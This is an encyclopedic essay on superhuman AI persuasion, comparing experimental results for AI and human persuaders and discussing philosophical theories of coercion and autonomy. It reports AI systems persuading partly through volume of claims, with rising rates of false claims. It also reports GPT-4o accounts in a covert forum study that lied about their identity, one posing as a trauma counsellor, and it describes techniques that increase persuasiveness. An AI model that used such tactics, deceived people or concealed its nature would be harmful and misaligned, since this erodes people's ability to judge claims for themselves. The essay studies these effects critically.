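# Superhuman persuasion, coercion and epistemic autonomy

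## The question and the terms it uses

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change people's minds more reliably than the most skilled human persuaders can. For some years the phrase referred to a forecast about artificial intelligence, but it now also describes some results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent AI systems moved opinions further in text conversations than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Political philosophy and epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, both bear on whether people or institutions with such systems would leave everyone else free to choose.

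### Argument as the alternative to force

Democratic thought treats argument and force as opposites. A government that jails its opponents has given up on convincing them, while a campaign that wins a vote by convincing people is usually thought to have respected them. This is because force works whether or not its target agrees, whereas an argument works only if the listener agrees, which gives the listener a kind of veto.

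But a veto protects people only if they can use it well. Someone who cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one will tend to accept whatever sounds best, which lets a persuader who controls what sounds best decide the answer. In ordinary public life, this danger is limited because listeners can follow most of what a speaker says, think of an objection overnight, or ask a friend who is about as clever as the speaker, and a rival of similar skill is usually ready to reply. These checks all depend on people having fairly similar abilities. The question is whether argument is still morally different from force when their abilities are far apart.

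Persuaders and their listeners have never had equal abilities. Barristers argue before juries and advertising agencies write for governments, yet few people conclude that the jury or the public was coerced. So inequality alone cannot be the problem. Either listeners can no longer effectively reject what a persuader says once the gap in ability is large enough, or the size of the gap is irrelevant and everything depends on how the persuader uses the advantage. Much of the disagreement about persuasive AI is over which of these views is right.

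### Where the worry came from

Suspicion of skilled persuaders is nearly as old as democracy. In the fifth century BC, travelling teachers called sophists charged fees to train Greeks in public speaking, and Plato distrusted them. In his dialogue *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that a trained speaker would beat a real physician if an assembly had to choose a public doctor. Socrates then gets him to admit that this works only on people who know no medicine. Plato's complaint is therefore about the relation between the speaker's skill and the audience's ignorance. The historical Gorgias went further in a showpiece speech defending Helen of Troy. He argued that if she was persuaded to leave with Paris, she was as blameless as if she had been taken by force.

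Gorgias's speaker had to be good at speaking, and he faced one crowd at a time. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, imagined a machine without either limit. A user types in any conclusion, including a moral one, along with the intended audience, and "the system will give you the most convincing arguments for it". Dai thought that nobody could then join a discussion, online or off, without risking the hijacking of their values. Kokotajlo (2020) opened *Persuasion Tools*, a speculative essay, with this passage, but he expected a milder outcome, with slow progress in persuasion, improving defences and some deterioration in how society reasons. He also quoted a reply by another writer, Benquo, who wondered whether most people already live in Dai's world. Perhaps they treat clever arguments as a security hole and judge speakers by whether they seem friendly, which would give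 them some protection but would mean giving up on argument.

The version that reached the newspapers came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 25 October 2023 he posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes". Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the post for Fox News as a warning. Altman added a claim about order. If he is right, AI will surpass people at persuasion while they still outperform it at many other things and still hold the votes and offices that make persuading them worthwhile. Three years later Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people (gamers' slang for beating an opponent with a single blow), possibly including himself. Tadepalli (2026),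 in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes both men and disagrees with them because the effects found in experiments have not shown up in elections.

### Working definitions

Writers often use "persuasion" and "manipulation" loosely. For instance, the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* raises the idea that manipulation can be good in a good cause, then gives the example of persuading people to eat better. Simon (2026) criticizes this conflation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. In his account, persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation skips that process by deceiving them.

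In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) adopts a definition of persuasion in general from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe: a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state by communicating with them, where that person has "some measure of freedom". This excludes failed attempts, chance remarks that happen to change someone's mind, and changes in a direction the persuader did not want. The freedom condition is meant to exclude coercion and manipulation, but McKenna admits that he has no theory of freedom to support it. On this definition, a speaker so able that the listener has no freedom is not persuading, however much their speech looks like an argument, but we still need to explain when a listener's freedom has been lost.

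Rational persuasion is narrower. It means changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons, which the listener recognises and acts on. McKenna uses an account by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas with four conditions: the persuader causes the listener to adopt the attitude; the persuader does so only by giving reasons for it; the listener adopts it because they recognise at least some of those reasons; and the persuader intends all of this. Suppose a friend argues for higher taxes, and her arguments don't convince you but prompt you to do your own reading, which does. Your friend has changed your mind without rationally persuading you, because her reasons are not why you adopted the view.

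Even this precise account leaves open how good the reasons have to be. Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, distinguishes persuasion, a psychological effect, from persuasiveness, a quality of the argument itself that a speaker achieves rationally in a contest with an opponent. Experiments on persuasion measure the effect, and a large effect does not establish that the argument has this quality. The democratic preference for argument over force seems to rest at least partly on that quality.

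Manipulation is influence that misuses or bypasses the listener's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and Simon's emphasis on deception is only one answer. Coercion uses threats or force to make someone act by leaving them no acceptable alternative. A man who hands his wallet to a robber knows what is happening and still believes the money is his, but the victim of a successful manipulator may never find out that he was manipulated, and may defend the resulting opinion as his own.

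Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs by deciding what to believe and whom to trust based on reasons one can assess. It does not require people to work everything out alone. A patient who accepts a diagnosis because she has good grounds to think her doctor competent still governs her own belief. The citizens in Plato's example, who cannot tell the physician from the orator and believe whoever speaks better, have lost some of this autonomy, even though nobody has threatened them and they may feel free.

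### Three gaps

People who worry about superhuman persuasion often have different inequalities in mind. The "persuasive gap" is the difference in how far two persuaders move the same kind of listener on the same question. Researchers usually state it in percentage points, meaning points on a 0–100 scale. If one persuader raises agreement by four points and another by ten, the gap between them is six points. In attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners rated their agreement with a policy before and after talking with a persuader. The researchers then compared the later ratings with those of people who had chatted about a nonpolitical topic.

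One such gap is between an AI system that conducts a conversation itself and a human expert who conducts a matching one unaided. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this gap, and it is the natural reading of "superhuman".

A different gap separates augmented people, who reason or argue with the help of a capable AI system, from unaugmented people, who don't have that help. The augmented person remains the speaker, and the help may range from a few suggested facts to a complete draft. This gap needs its own experiments. Comparing AI with humans doesn't show how large it is, because a user may edit out what made the AI's text effective, or may give the text a credibility that a machine lacks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes one such experiment with 7,996 readers. Each reader saw five paragraphs, two by people writing alone, two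 that involved AI assistance, and one on a neutral subject such as lighthouses or coral reefs, and gave an opinion on the matching proposition before and after each. The study also sorts the paragraphs by how much distortion the AI introduced, which is sensible because an augmented person may argue well for something slightly different from what they think.

The remaining gap is between suppliers, the companies or states that build and control the AI systems persuaders use, and everyone else. A supplier need not argue with anybody to gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it can favour one side of a contest by choosing which positions its models will argue for, and that this would give it influence even if every user had equal access. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) is mainly concerned with a related danger, that a few powerful actors will come to dominate the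 "marketplace of arguments", his term for the arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political issues. Strictly speaking, the gap between suppliers and everyone else is one of control, and comparing people's ratings before and after a single conversation would not detect it.

Confusing these gaps leads to remedies that address the wrong one. Giving every citizen the same AI assistant would do much to close the gap between augmented and unaugmented people. But it would not weaken the supplier's position and would quite possibly strengthen it, since both sides of every dispute would then depend on the same company. Breaking up the supplier would not help a voter alone in a conversation with a system that argues far better than she does.

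### A constructed case

An imaginary example brings the three gaps together. A town of 100,000 voters must decide by referendum whether to hand its water system to an automated authority, which would set prices, order repairs and choose which districts lose supply first in a drought. At first, 45,000 voters favour the plan and 55,000 oppose it. Everyone will vote, so the plan passes if 5,001 opponents change sides. Twenty residents who support it lease a highly capable AI system from a supplier and use it to talk with voters in private, one-on-one text conversations. The residents direct the system, which writes the replies, and they tell each voter that they are using it. The plan's opponents have no such help.

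Conversations in the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes. At that length, speaking with the whole town would take roughly 23,000 hours. Twenty people working eight hours a day would need about 146 days, while a system holding a thousand conversations at once would finish within a day. The elite debaters in the same study averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. Over a six-turn conversation, each voter would get about 1,760 words from an AI system, compared with 320 from a debater.

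Parts of this example already happen. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (David Altman, 2026) describes political players and advocacy groups who use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Real campaigns, however, lack the audience that the group has in the imaginary town, where everybody answers. In the 2026 American midterm elections, Tadepalli recounts, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbots. The example assumes that everybody answers because the moral question is what to say about such persuasion if it works.

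The group can go about its campaign in five ways:

- It says only true things, and it sets out the best case against the plan beside the best case for it. Enough voters come round anyway.
- It says only true things but leaves out those that would hurt the plan. McKenna compares a historian who picks facts to flatter a favourite figure: he may count as engaging in rational persuasion, and he is clearly being manipulative.
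- It times its messages to weak moments, writing to a voter late at night after a double shift, or in the hour after a burst pipe has flooded the kitchen.
- It backs its arguments with a threat. Some members own the pumps that the town rents, and they let voters know that they will switch them off if the plan fails.
- It argues for the plan, but it could have won just as easily for the opposite conclusion, had its members wanted the town to keep the water system in public hands.

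The last variation differs from most human advocacy, where the truth of a claim tends to help the person arguing for it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human advisers argued for answers that were sometimes true and sometimes false. Advisers who had to argue against their own first answer succeeded in 74% of final trials when the new answer was true and in 26% when it was false. AI advisers showed this advantage for true answers less clearly. A voter who finds a human advocate convincing therefore has modest evidence that the advocate is right, but would have no such evidence from being convinced by the town's AI system if it could win for either side.

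## How much better AI persuades than people do

Whether the twenty residents could win their referendum depends on how much further their AI system moves a voter than an ordinary campaigner would, and on how many voters will talk to it. Researchers have measured the effect of a single conversation fairly well, at least for text chats between strangers. They know much less about persuading people who have not signed up for an experiment, and most of the current disagreement is about how well the experimental results apply to those people.

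### AI systems against expert humans

The most direct measurement comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who are based mainly at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with a total of 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

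Three of the experiments were about political attitudes. Listeners rated a British policy on three 0–100 questions before and after a text chat, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The control group had a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o. This accounts for the slightly different numbers people often give when they answer a question twice, and for the possibility that a pleasant conversation makes them more agreeable whatever it is about. An effect of eight points means that listeners ended up eight points nearer to the persuader's position than similar people who had talked about something unrelated, not that 8% of listeners changed sides.

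The AI systems faced four groups of people. The first was 132 random members of an online survey panel. Since random members may be poor persuaders, the researchers also ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 panel members and invited back roughly the top tenth as a second group. The third group was 56 elite debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best performers in every group except the first could win up to £1,000.

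| Human persuaders | Their own effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved listeners by about 13 points, more than any human group did. Their smallest lead, over elite debaters, had a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. People have always differed in how persuasive they are, but in this setting the AI systems' lead over elite debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over random laypeople.

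A few people might be much more persuasive than their group's average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders, counting some twice because they took part in two experiments. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9 in the same two experiments. The AI systems were also more persuasive than people on all ten policy issues. Among listeners who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking with a person, depending on the human group.

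The fourth experiment measured donations instead of ratings. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that fractions of a pound may be poor evidence about real decisions to donate. That is a fair objection to any large claim about fundraising, but the result is still some evidence against the suspicion that listeners merely say what a persuader wants to hear, because these listeners gave up money they could have kept.

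The systems tested were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released more capable models.

### Why the AI systems won

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to narrow the gap, first by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they moved listeners by 9.7 points, which was not reliably better than before, and the AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

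Slowing the AI systems down worked much better. The researchers made some of them wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages of about 55 words, as the debaters did. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers randomly assigned listeners to a slowed or a full-speed system, so this is good evidence that throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time, causes much of the advantage. It also counts against the idea that superhuman persuasion comes from deeper insight into the listener's mind, because the slowed systems had the same knowledge as the fast ones but argued only about as well as a very well-prepared champion.

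Hackenburg and colleagues think more text persuades better because it carries more claims. Full-speed AI systems made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and slowed ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Slowing the systems also lowered listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, each by almost 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell less, by about seven points.

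Claim density, as the researchers call it, cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching led debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI systems made more than twice as many claims but were no more persuasive. Each further claim may add less than the one before, or debaters may make each claim more persuasive by choosing it well. The researchers randomly assigned speed and length, but not the number of claims, so the evidence on claim density is correlational.

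A large number of claims might also persuade a listener in different ways. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that answers her particular worry, or she might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell these possibilities apart, but the difference matters a lot for rational persuasion, which requires that the listener recognise a reason and adopt the view because of it. A listener who hears her own worry answered meets that condition, but one who is impressed that there were 37 points probably doesn't.

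The findings on accuracy suggest that AI may persuade partly through the number of claims it makes, whether or not they are true. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in the persuasive effect, less than the number of all claims did. The proportion of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to the listener's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot.

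### Persuasiveness and accuracy pull apart

The AI systems in that contest were told to argue with facts and evidence, an instruction taken from an earlier, larger study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. It reports 76,977 participants, while Simon gives more than 42,000 people, perhaps because some took part more than once. The study had no human persuaders, so it doesn't measure the gap between AI and people, but it is the best evidence on what makes one AI system more persuasive than another.

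A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, solely because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training, in which a developer shapes how the finished model behaves. A developer can therefore change how persuasive its system is without building a bigger one, and so can people with far fewer resources. The researchers had a small, freely available model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with one of the GPT-4o versions.

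Personalising the conversation by giving models information about the listener, such as their initial opinion, age and party, added only about 0.4 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that campaigners use successfully, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

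The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most effective settings would move listeners by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

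The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a system under pressure to produce many facts soon runs out of well-supported ones and starts making false claims. If so, a group that restricts its system to true statements may lose little persuasive force when there are plenty of true things to say, but more when there are few.

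### Voters during real campaigns

A companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested AI persuasion around elections rather than on policy statements in a survey. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American part, in which, before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by two to three points on a 0–100 scale. According to Polskie Radio, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. These shifts were about four times as large as those from video advertisements in earlier American campaigns.

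Effects were larger elsewhere. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters moved by ten points or more in many cases across the two studies. Rand told News Central TV, in *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland reported a different voting intention afterwards, compared with one in 25 in the United States. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. One plausible reason is that most Americans had long since made up their minds about Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. A referendum on who should run the water system looks more like the ballot measure in that respect.

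Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the participants knew the model would try to persuade them. Knowing this did not cancel the effect. The models were instructed to stick to facts, yet those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Two campaigns using the same system could therefore mislead their voters to different degrees without intending to.

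Older research seems to contradict the idea that AI persuades better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. The pooled estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval that includes zero. But results varied so much between studies that the average describes few of them well.

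The meta-analysis and the newer experiments disagree less than they seem to. The meta-analysis ends in May 2025 and covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Five of its 12 comparisons used single messages of under 200 words, too short for AI to use the throughput that gave it the advantage in later experiments. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, back-and-forth conversation favoured AI more than single messages did, although they warn that 12 comparisons are too few to support such an analysis. The older and newer results are consistent if AI is not much better than people at writing a short message but considerably better at conducting a long exchange.

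### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the listeners from their attitude experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversation. In this group the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI effect was still 1.5 points larger, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. Among the people from the charity experiment, who received a new £1 to divide about four and a half months later, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable lasting effect on giving.

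Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American election experiment. Linch also cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction that was still present two months later. These studies used different models and topics, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of decay. Still, much of an ordinary political shift seems to disappear within weeks, and most of it within a year.

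This makes timing important for the town. The effect of a conversation on the evening before the referendum needs to last only one day. If voters have returned to their earlier views by the following summer, the automated authority will already be in place. For slower changes, such as a shift in what people think about immigration, a single conversation matters little. It is not yet known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a subject for future work.

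### People who argue with AI's help

None of these contests measures how much more persuasive people become with AI's help. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text.

Few experiments have studied people who get AI help during a conversation. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It gave one partner in a divisive online political conversation an assistant that suggested messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but policy positions did not change. The assistant was meant to improve the conversation rather than win it, so the result does not show that AI help fails to persuade.

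The throughput result allows a rough estimate of how much AI help would add to a layperson's persuasiveness, though no experiment has tested it. If a random layperson typed out an AI system's replies word for word, at a debater's length and speed, her listener would get the same kind of replies that the slowed AI systems gave. Those systems matched the coached debaters at about 9.7 points. Random laypeople who argued for themselves achieved 4.7, so AI help would add about five points. That would roughly double her effect and put her slightly above an elite debater without coaching.

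This estimate could be too high. She might soften a reply that sounds unlike her, or take longer because she has to read each message before typing it. A friend may also notice that she suddenly knows a lot about water pricing. But the estimate could easily be too low. If she can paste the replies, the speed limit that produced the tie no longer applies, and her effect could approach the 13 points of an unrestricted system. Speaking might also help her, since the debaters typed about 34 words a minute and most people talk several times faster. However, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that spoken conversation differs from text in more than speed, so the overall effect of speaking is unknown.

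### From paid conversations to real audiences

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that AI systems beat professionals in experiments but places their overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. This is partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include deception, building relationships, capturing attention and changing what a whole community takes for granted. A system could win every 14-minute text chat and still be bad at most of these. Linch would also expect to see more effects in the world if AI were generally as persuasive as professionals.

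Tadepalli looked for such effects in the 2026 American midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. Successful AI persuasion should therefore have produced a late swing toward Republicans, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because it concerns advertisements rather than conversations. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation moved people 41–52% further than a written message from the same model. Vargiu and Nai also estimate that political advertising usually shifts the vote by less than one percentage point, so a four-point polling error could have hidden the effect even if AI had made the advertisements much more persuasive.

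Foreign influence operations also provide little evidence that AI is powerfully persuasive. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These failures show that it is hard to get an audience, but not how persuasive the messages would have been to people who paid attention.

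Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments offer "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to take part, pay attention to the AI system and trust it by default, while a real canvasser has to get people to listen at all. Simon likewise thinks persuading people is the easy part compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI text costs almost nothing to produce, but the saving is modest because campaigns still have to pay to reach voters.

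In the imaginary town, the plan fails if too few opponents talk to the system, however persuasive it is. The 48% conversion rate from the experiments is a generous assumption, because volunteers may be easier to persuade than other people. At that rate, if all 55,000 opponents take part, 26,400 change sides, more than five times the number the plan needs. If only 1.7% reply, as in the campaign that Tadepalli describes, the system talks to 935 opponents and converts about 450, which is too few for the plan to work. To win, the group must get about 19% of the opponents to talk to the system. Human persuaders, at the rates in the experiments, would need to talk to between 27% and 38%.

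Researchers in Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile among real users for changing minds, while OpenAI's own test of similar arguments, which used paid raters, had put the same model at around the 78th. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. In this case the effect was larger outside the laboratory than inside it, though the forum's users come looking for arguments.

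AI assistants are a more important exception. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Someone who asks an assistant how to vote on the water system has started the conversation herself. So the difficulty of getting attention protects people much less from the supplier of an assistant they already use than from campaigns that must approach strangers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves aside AI that controls a platform, so the missing effects in the midterms are not evidence about this case.

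### Whether people are vigilant

Attention might not be enough to persuade people if they are good at resisting what they hear. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are far less gullible than most theories of propaganda imply. He reasons that communication could hardly have evolved if believing others had usually left listeners worse off. People therefore check a message against what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier calls this open vigilance, "open" because a good argument can lead people to accept a conclusion they would otherwise have rejected. In his view, most mass persuasion fails, and propaganda works best on people who were already inclined to agree.

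Some of the experimental results fit this theory. Models persuaded best when they made factual claims, most of which were accurate, so many listeners may have been responding sensibly to evidence. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, as one would expect if knowledge helps people check claims. People also react to signs of whose side a speaker is on. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus view to people who held a mistaken belief about the economy, and it persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased.

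Other results fit badly with Mercier's view that listeners are vigilant. Vigilant listeners should notice when a partner makes many false claims, but people in the 2026 contest hardly did. Mercier could reply that nobody can check 37 unfamiliar claims in 14 minutes, and that people would learn over time which sources to trust. If so, experiments with a single anonymous partner make the danger look greater than it is, because they give people no chance to learn.

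*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* had participants discuss five reasoning questions, one after another, with an AI adviser whose earlier answers had all been right or all been wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people learned quickly, following the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without the answers, they followed the unreliable adviser 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. In another of the paper's experiments, people trusted AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), even with feedback.

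So people can be vigilant about AI, but only if they find out soon enough whether it was right. They can check the answer to a physics question in a minute, but the town's voters would have to wait for the first drought to learn whether the system had told them the truth about which districts would lose their water.

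## Coercion, and whether an argument can coerce

A voter may discover in the first drought that the AI system misled her about whose water would be cut first, and protest that the campaign left her no choice. Gorgias defended Helen of Troy in the same way. If that defence ever holds, very skilful persuasion is a form of coercion, like robbery and blackmail, and a democracy that forbids those has a reason to forbid it too.

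According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, people sometimes call peer pressure, advertising and even upbringing coercive, but philosophers mostly use the word more narrowly and exclude emotional manipulation and wheedling by stipulation. Whether skilled argument can coerce depends on whether it shares the features that make a threat coercive, not on how loosely people use the word.

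### What makes a threat coercive

Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate with an article in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his analysis, one person coerces another not to do something if and only if six conditions hold:

- The coercer aims to keep the other person from choosing a certain action.
- The coercer communicates a claim to that person.
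- The claim indicates that the coercer will respond to the action by bringing about something that makes it less desirable than refraining.
- The person finds the claim credible.
- The person does not perform the action.
- Part of the person's reason is to make the announced consequence less likely.

A robber attaches a consequence to keeping one's wallet, but a travel agent who provides a holiday only to customers who pay also attaches a consequence to not paying. Nozick separated threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber is threatening to make his victim worse off than the baseline. People who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one, so the travel agent is only making an offer.

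"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and now promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

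Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which became the standard treatment, relied on moral judgement more openly and used two tests. The proposer must indicate that he will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. The threat of a beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though it would not entitle her to commit murder. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that such moralised accounts make justified coercion hard to describe. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting properly, yet he seems to be coercing the gunman.

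In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. A man stuck for life in a pit, with enough food but nothing to decide except when to eat and sleep, lacks adequate options even if he fell in by accident. Raz thought that coercion reduces a person's options and subjects her will to someone else's, while manipulation distorts how she chooses among her options without reducing them.

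Harry Frankfurt set a much more demanding standard in 1973. On his account, a coercive threat makes the victim want to escape the penalty so badly that he will do what the coercer demands, whether or not he wants to do it or thinks it reasonable. Frankfurt believed that coercion removes moral responsibility, and that only an irresistible threat could do this. Few other philosophers require irresistibility. Many people respond to threats deliberately, and it would be odd to say that a robber didn't coerce his victim just because she stayed calm.

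These accounts all begin with the effect of a threat on the victim's choice. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) begins with the coercer's power, reviving a view that was common before Nozick. On this view, coercion is the use of a power to determine what someone else will or will not do, most clearly through force, violence or threats of them. Imprisonment is a central case, although Nozick's conditions exclude it because the jailer doesn't work through the prisoner's choices. A law against murder is also coercive, even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway. A robber with a fake gun coerces too, because he relies on what real gunmen have done to people who refused.

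### The argument and its premises

Someone who thinks that a superhuman persuader coerces people might argue as follows:

1. Coercion removes the ability to choose otherwise.
2. A far superior persuader can make disagreement psychologically impossible.
3. So such persuasion coerces.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because two acts can have the same effect without being the same kind of act. Drowning and shooting can both stop the heart, but shooting someone is not drowning them. The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that *anything* that removes the ability to choose otherwise is coercion. Each version of the premise has problems.

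The original version is false of most threats. A robber's victim can refuse and take the consequences. Aquinas held that fear of violence does not make an act involuntary, and Hobbes thought that agreements made out of fear were binding. Usually the victim has instead lost any acceptable alternative. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti accordingly defines a choice as voluntary unless the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. By that definition, a voter whom the AI system has convinced chooses voluntarily. She could still vote against the plan without penalty, but she votes for it because she now thinks it is better.

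A mathematical proof is a counterexample to the stronger version, that an argument coerces whenever it leaves someone unable to disagree. Suppose someone believes that a finite list contains every prime number. Euclid multiplied all the numbers on such a list together and added one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so none of them is a factor. But every whole number above one has a prime factor, so the list is missing at least one prime. Anyone who follows these steps can no longer believe the list is complete, even if they want to, but a teacher who shows them the proof has not coerced them.

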